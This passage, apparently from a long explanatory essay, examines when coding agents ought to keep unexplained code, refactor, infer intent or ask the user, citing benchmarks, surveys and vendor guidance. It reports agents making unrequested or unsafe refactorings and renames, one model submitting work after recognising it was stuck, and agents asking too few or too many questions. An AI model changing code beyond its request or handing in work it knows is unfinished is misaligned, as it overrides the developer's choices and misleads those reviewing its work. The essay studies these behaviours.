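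Two language models then judged whether the agents' refactorings were necessary. One labeled 46% of them unnecessary and the other 58%. Between 50% and 71% of the patches with refactorings contained at least one that was unnecessary or unsafe, or 11% to 15% of all patches. The models didn't judge the human refactorings, so we can't conclude that people were more disciplined.

An unnecessary edit doesn't always override a preference. The agents' most common refactoring was to give a name to part of a long expression, and there is no sign that the original programmers cared about keeping those expressions long. One failed patch comes closer to overriding a preference. The task was to let a Java library update an existing object while reading data. Successful patches added a new method beside the old one, but this patch added a parameter to the old method. Other code still required the original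 version, so the program didn't compile. Across the whole set, Tian and colleagues found that patches with refactorings had less than half the odds of compiling, after allowing for differences such as task difficulty and patch size.

Renaming is the most direct way to replace somebody's choice with a more usual one. In their collection of agent commits, discussed earlier, Horikawa and colleagues separately examined the 26.1% that were explicitly intended as refactoring. Variable renames made up 7.6% of the refactorings in these commits, compared with 3.3% in an earlier study of human programmers. But a developer may have requested the renaming, or the agent may have been renaming its own variables. Projects accepted 87% of the pull requests in the collection, which suggests that they seldom objected strongly. OpenAI's Codex made 89% of the commits, so the result is weak evidence about other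 agents.

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) reports the most dramatic numbers, but on a different question. A simulated user asked for more refactoring ten times in a row without ever specifying what to change. The study used five models and 60 small Java programs that were already fairly clean. The models left the code unedited in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the smallest programs, they rewrote the equivalent of 8 to 31 times the original code before they first stopped, although standard measures of code quality improved mostly in the first turn.

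The agents in this experiment kept doing what the user asked when they should have declined, so it is evidence of too much compliance rather than of overriding. It is still relevant to odd code, because each additional pass could delete something whose purpose isn't obvious. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on the small programs, after about three turns, but when the requests continued, it changed more code after stopping than any other model did.

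None of these experiments measured the central case directly. To do that, researchers would have to put a deliberate oddity with a discoverable reason into a project, ask an agent to clean up the code, and count how often the agent removed the oddity. The cleanup tasks in RepoClean come closest, but the obsolete code there had no reason to stay.

### The case for leaving odd code alone

In 1929, the English writer G. K. Chesterton described a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. Chesterton argued that the reformer should find out why someone put it there before asking to remove it. Somebody once thought the fence was worth the effort, and the reformer may simply not know why. Programmers often cite "Chesterton's fence" when a colleague wants to delete strange code.

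Under the principle of Chesterton's fence, an agent may delete the branch once it has found the commit about Italian billing calls and confirmed that the company no longer has Italian customers.

Some rules may also be worth keeping even though they have no practical use. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule silly if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, though they stress that such rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them. They imagine an AI system learning from the Awá, a people in Brazil, how to make arrows. Awá men smoke the feathers as well as the shafts, use only dark feathers and make far more arrows than they need. On nine hunting trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine.

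A system that looked for the purpose of each step would probably keep those that make an arrow fly straight and drop the rest, which would break the group's rules. Others mock the one man who makes his arrows differently, very long and with bright feathers. So a preference can be real and matter to people even when an observer is right that it does nothing useful.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used simulations to ask why groups would have such rules. Members had to decide whether to stay in a group without knowing how many others would enforce its rules. Each silly rule gave them another low-stakes chance to find out. Groups with many silly rules survived false alarms about enforcement better, and broke up faster when enforcement really had collapsed. This worked only if following the rules was a small burden. At the largest burden shown, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly.

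Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, found a related effect in simulated agents learning a group's rules. A taboo on poisonous berries helped the agents, and adding a taboo on a harmless berry made them better at learning to enforce and obey taboos in general.

Software projects have similar rules, such as those about the order of imported modules or the wording of changelog entries. We can only guess whether they help a team as the simulations suggest, since none of these studies tested programmers. But the condition that a rule take little effort to follow does carry over. An agent can follow an arbitrary naming rule with almost no effort, so it has little reason to break one.

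### The case against deference

An agent that always follows the surrounding code will also copy its defects. The choices Zhu and colleagues studied were harmless, but the experiment gives no reason to think agents would follow a faulty pattern less readily. If a developer asks for a `normalize_fax` beside `normalize_phone`, an agent that follows local precedent may reproduce the doubled country code. The next agent will find two functions that behave this way and may mistake the bug for a convention. Zhao and colleagues found that models that read faulty code tend to write tests that require the fault.

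Some precedents are also too dangerous to follow. If every query in a project pastes users' text directly into a database command, an attacker may be able to take over the database. An agent adding another query should use the safe method, even if no other query in the project does, and explain why.

A developer who asks for a cleanup has given direct evidence that they dislike something about the present code, but an agent that finds a possible reason for every line will return it unchanged. Removing things can be right even in a repair. In Tian and colleagues' data, patches whose refactorings removed something, such as an unused parameter, had 4.6 times the odds of solving the issue, after adjusting for model, agent program and task difficulty. However, only 114 patches included such a removal, and a correlation doesn't establish that deleting helped.

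The age of the request also matters. The commit about Italy is several years old, while the developer asked for a cleanup today. If the developer had written "remove the country special cases", the agent should usually have done so, after pointing out what would happen to Italian numbers.

### What the makers of agents ask for

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to respect standards that the user hasn't stated. For example, a user probably doesn't want Claude to switch programming languages. If the user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way.

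OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, says that a model transforming a text, for instance by translating or annotating it, shouldn't change aspects the user didn't ask it to change. It also says that if the conversation seems to be heading away from the user's broader goals, the model should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision.

In the instructions it released with its Codex command-line tool in 2025, OpenAI told the agent to do exactly what the user asked when working in an existing codebase, follow the codebase's style, and avoid unnecessary changes to file and variable names. The agent could mention unrelated bugs but not fix them. In a new project, it could be more ambitious. In its instructions for the Gemini command-line tool, from the same year, Google told the agent to follow the project's conventions and check with the user before going significantly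 beyond the request.

All four have the agent raise disagreement in its message to the user and keep it out of the code, but they differ in how much they leave to the agent's judgement. "Don't fix unrelated bugs" is easy to follow and check, while "respect unstated standards" covers far more cases but requires the agent to infer the standards correctly.

In the phone-number request, "clean it up" arguably puts the whole function within scope, so a rule against unrelated changes doesn't protect the Italian branch. Respecting unstated standards does protect it, if the agent reads the history. An agent following this guidance would replace the slow loop, simplify the branch without changing any results, and leave the doubled country code as it is but report it to the developer. It would also explain that it kept the zero for Italy because of the old billing failure.

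## Choosing between inferring and asking

The agent could ask the developer whether the Italian branch matters instead of inferring it. A question is worth asking when the trouble of asking is smaller than the loss the answer is expected to prevent.

### What a question is worth

The stakes are the same as before, 1 for keeping a useless branch and 50 for removing a needed one. Suppose the agent hasn't read the commit message yet and is 60% confident that somebody needs the branch. Keeping it has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1, or 0.4, and removing it has an expected loss of 0.6 × 50, or 30, so without an answer the agent would keep it. A perfectly reliable answer would reduce the expected loss from 0.4 to 0, so the question is worth at most 0.4.

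| What the agent knows | Chance the branch is needed | Expected loss if kept | Expected loss if removed | Most a question is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No Italian test, but the branch has survived several edits | 60% | 0.40 | 30 | 0.40 |
| The same, plus the commit message about billing calls | 97% | 0.03 | 48 | 0.03 |
| Strong evidence that the company has left Italy | 2% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
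| `IT` is no longer in `CODES` | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If interrupting the developer carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent should ask if it hasn't read the commit message, but not if it has. The agent would have kept the branch even without the message, but reading it makes the question unnecessary. Reading an old commit takes the agent a few seconds and the developer no time.

Asking is most valuable when the chance is about 2%, because keeping and removing then look equally bad. An agent that asks whenever it is unsure would ask most readily at 50%, where an answer is only about half as valuable.

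People's answers can also be wrong. Suppose the developer is right 90% of the time about whether old code is needed. If the agent starts at 60% and the developer says "no, delete it", the chance that the branch is needed falls to 14%. That is still far above the 2% threshold for removal, so the agent should keep the branch whatever the developer says. The answer could change the decision only if the developer were right at least about 98.7% of the time. A better question would mention the failed billing calls and ask whether the company still has Italian customers, because the developer is more likely to know that.

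The general rule compares the best action now with the best action after each possible answer:

value of a question = sum of [P(answer) × value of the best action after that answer] − value of the best action now

Dong, Hu and colleagues had language models apply this rule in *Value of Information* (2026). The model assigns probabilities to what the user might want, generates possible answers to each question, and estimates how good its best action would be after each answer. It asks the question whose expected benefit most exceeds the burden on the user, and acts once no question is worth the burden. The tasks included diagnosing diseases, predicting which flight someone would choose, and shopping from a vague request. In 18 of 20 conditions, the rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative, such as asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. But the researchers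 specified the value of success and the burden of each question, which a coding agent has to guess.

A simpler test, which doesn't need such numbers, is whether any answer to the question would change the program. *CONTRA* (2026) selects questions this way. On underspecified programming problems, it balanced finding necessary questions against avoiding unnecessary ones better than the coding agents Claude Code and OpenHands did when all three used the same model.

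### How much asking recovers

A request for new software leaves more to ask about than a request to tidy one function. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs from the website Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The coding agent received an incomplete request and some files, and could question a simulated client without limit. The client was a language model with the complete requirements, and another model checked its replies. The agent then had to build the software without contacting the client again.

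Nine models passed all the acceptance tests in 39% to 67% of the tasks, with GPT-6 Astra doing best. The researchers also ran two weaker models without client contact and with the complete requirements.

| Model and measure | No contact | After asking | Complete requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, whole tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
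| GPT-5.6 Luna, individual requirements met | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, individual requirements met | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% |

Asking closed 62.3% of the gap in whole tasks for GPT-5.6 Luna and 51.5% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The scores without contact probably understate how well inference works, because the tests needed agreed commands and input and output formats, and an agent that couldn't ask the client had to find these in the files or guess them. Even so, both models met more than a third of the individual requirements without asking.

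The agents also stopped asking too soon. Excluding conversations of unusual length, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model, when the agent decided it was ready. The agents didn't always understand what the client told them, either. When Li and colleagues later quizzed them on requirements the client had fully explained, 2.8% to 6.4% of the answers were wrong.

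Real clients are often less helpful than this one. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of simulated user, based on conversations between developers and coding agents: one was precise, one was vague and one kept changing the requirements. The 341 tasks were games, small apps and websites. The initial requests averaged 13 tokens, about one short sentence, while the complete documents behind them averaged 193 requirements.

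Six models questioned these users and then wrote a requirements document. About 45% of their questions to the precise user clarified at least one requirement, compared with 21% for the user who changed requirements and 18% for the vague user. Chen and colleagues gave each document 1 point for every requirement covered, 0 for every omission and −1 for every contradiction, then averaged the points. Asking questions raised the average score from 0.21 to 0.49, closing about 36% of the gap to a perfect score.

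GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best documents, although only 20% of its questions were useful, the lowest share of any model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share, 33%, but its documents scored less than half as high. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the best documents when it couldn't ask questions, so much of its advantage seems to come from inferring what such software usually needs.

The researchers then had Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, build the software from three different starting points.

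| Kind of software | Short request only | Document written without asking | Document written after asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| Small apps | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

Each row has its own scoring system, so the rows can't be compared. The researchers also didn't have Codex build from the complete requirements, so we can't calculate how much of the gap in the finished software was closed by asking.

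### Whether agents notice what is missing

In these two experiments, the researchers told the agents to clarify the request, so the agents didn't have to notice for themselves that anything was missing. *Ambig-SWE* tested whether models would notice by giving them either a full bug report or a short summary of it. The models almost never asked questions when their instructions didn't mention asking. When told it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44% of the summaries and asked unnecessarily on 8% of the full reports. Stronger encouragement cut these figures to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the instructions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the summaries were so bare that the gaps should have been easy to spot.

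In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made the gaps harder to notice. They started with coding tasks and database queries that models could usually solve, then hid three to five necessary details in each or made them unclear. For example, one query was for "quick pit stops" but didn't define "quick". The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about a hidden detail. The table shows how often each model succeeded in at least one of three attempts, and what share of the hidden details it asked about.

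| Model | Queries, complete information | Queries, had to ask | Details asked about | Coding, complete information | Coding, had to ask | Details asked about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

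The success rates are low partly because an agent had to resolve every hidden detail to pass. The share of hidden details that agents asked about is therefore a better measure of whether they noticed the gaps, and in coding it never exceeded 37%. Only 26% to 57% of their questions concerned a hidden detail, depending on the model and the type of task. The GPT models mostly continued with a wrong belief. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

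Trinh and colleagues rejected any detail that an agent could find or guess, so their test covers asking only in cases where inference can't work. They would have rejected the Italian zero, because an agent can find it in the history. SWE-RPG is closer to everyday work on existing code, because agents could recover much of the missing information from the repository.

Agents can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding questions about hidden details and penalising irrelevant ones. The model improved on new tasks, and training on database queries also helped with coding. The study used only 30 test tasks of each kind, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

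Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained an even smaller model to ask about information that affects success and that users can supply. The agent's performance seemed to suffer most when it lacked error messages and similar details of the failure, although the differences between categories of missing information were not statistically clear. The trained model used 26% of its questions to ask for such details, compared with 10% for GPT-5.

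| Who wrote the questions | Average number of questions | Bugs fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Trained model | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

The two sets of questions were about equally useful, since the difference was only three bugs out of 250, but the trained model needed about 40% fewer questions. In one case the trained model asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer.

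Reading first also reduces the number of questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code and then asked roughly four questions per task, mostly about things they couldn't learn from the code. When the instructions required Qwen 3 Coder to ask questions, it began asking immediately and averaged six, but obtained only slightly more information than Claude Sonnet 4.

### The case against frequent questions

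Developers sometimes want agents to ask. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. It found that 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. But every extra question adds to the work of supervising the agent, and 63% rated at least half of the listed supervision activities, such as reviewing unfamiliar code, as very or extremely demanding.

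People also stop paying attention to frequent requests. In the same survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. A developer who has already clicked "yes" twenty times today may click it again when the agent asks whether to delete the Italian branch. That would be worse than no answer, because the agent would treat it as informed consent. (These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general.)

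The person making the request may also not know the answer. The developer who wants `normalize_phone` cleaned up may have joined the company after the billing calls failed. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol typically asked the vague user 14 or 15 rounds of questions, and only 8% of those questions clarified anything. Unanswerable questions can also harm the result. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained their model without the reward for answerable questions, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, hardly more than with no questions at all. Active inverse reward design avoids some of these problems by looking for questions that the designer should find easy to answer.

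A question causes the longest delay when the agent is working unattended. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. If a developer leaves an agent running overnight and it stops at midnight to ask a question, the work waits until the developer returns in the morning.

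Li and colleagues found that asking everything at the start worked better than allowing questions throughout development. Allowing questions throughout lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with newer answers, but the evidence for this is only indirect.

But an agent can't ask about a gap it hasn't found yet. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a database request without the database or its documentation, the share of hidden details it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. This is compatible with the SWE-Clar results, because the agents there could inspect the files before asking. The best order is probably to read the artifacts, ask the important questions together, and only then write code. If another gap appears during the night, the agent can work on parts that don't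 depend on the answer.

Working alone for too long is also risky, because later work builds on early mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta tested chains of 20 requests and found that telling the agent once that something was wrong recovered part of the lost performance, while a fresh start without that information did not. So one check by a person partway through could be worth a short interruption.

Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When Anthropic classified why it stopped, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic acknowledges that some of these questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, so we can't tell from the counts whether the agent asks about the right things.

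### Options between guessing and asking

An agent can state an assumption and carry on, for example by writing, "I assumed that you still bill customers in Italy, so I kept the zero." The developer has to respond only if the assumption is wrong. Suppose the agent is 60% confident that the branch is needed, and the developer would notice and correct a wrong assumption half the time. Stating the assumption reduces the expected loss from keeping the branch from 0.4 to 0.2 without interrupting anyone. If the agent deleted the branch and stated the opposite assumption, the expected loss would fall from 30 to 15, which is still far too high to justify the deletion.

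Writing assumptions down also seems to help the agent itself. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Codex did better on all three kinds of software when working from a document the model had written without asking anyone. The document contained no new information from the user, so the gain must have come from working out the details before coding. The experiment didn't test whether people read such documents or correct the mistakes in them.

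Another option is to make changes that are easy to undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Deleting the Italian branch counts as reversible by this standard, since one Git command restores the code. But restoring the code doesn't undo the billing calls that fail before someone notices.

The agent can also separate the safe part of the cleanup from the risky part. It could deliver the faster loop and the simplified condition now, then propose deleting the Italian branch as a separate change, with the old commit message attached. The developer can then accept the safe changes without deciding about the deletion. The simplified condition also reduces the expected loss from keeping the branch. If it provides 90% of the benefit of deleting the branch, that loss is only 0.04 at 60% confidence,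 which is less than the 0.1 loss from asking.

The survey by Wu and colleagues gives this approach some indirect support. Of the developers, 51% had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested, and 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of those who answered wanted limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of its actions, or a way to undo them. The survey didn't test whether separate proposals lead to better decisions.

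If the developer doesn't know whether anyone needs the branch, the agent could propose recording how often it runs over the next month. That would replace a guess with evidence, although the record could still miss a customer who is called once a year. Each proposal also takes time to read, so an agent that makes ten a day interrupts the developer as much as one that asks ten questions.
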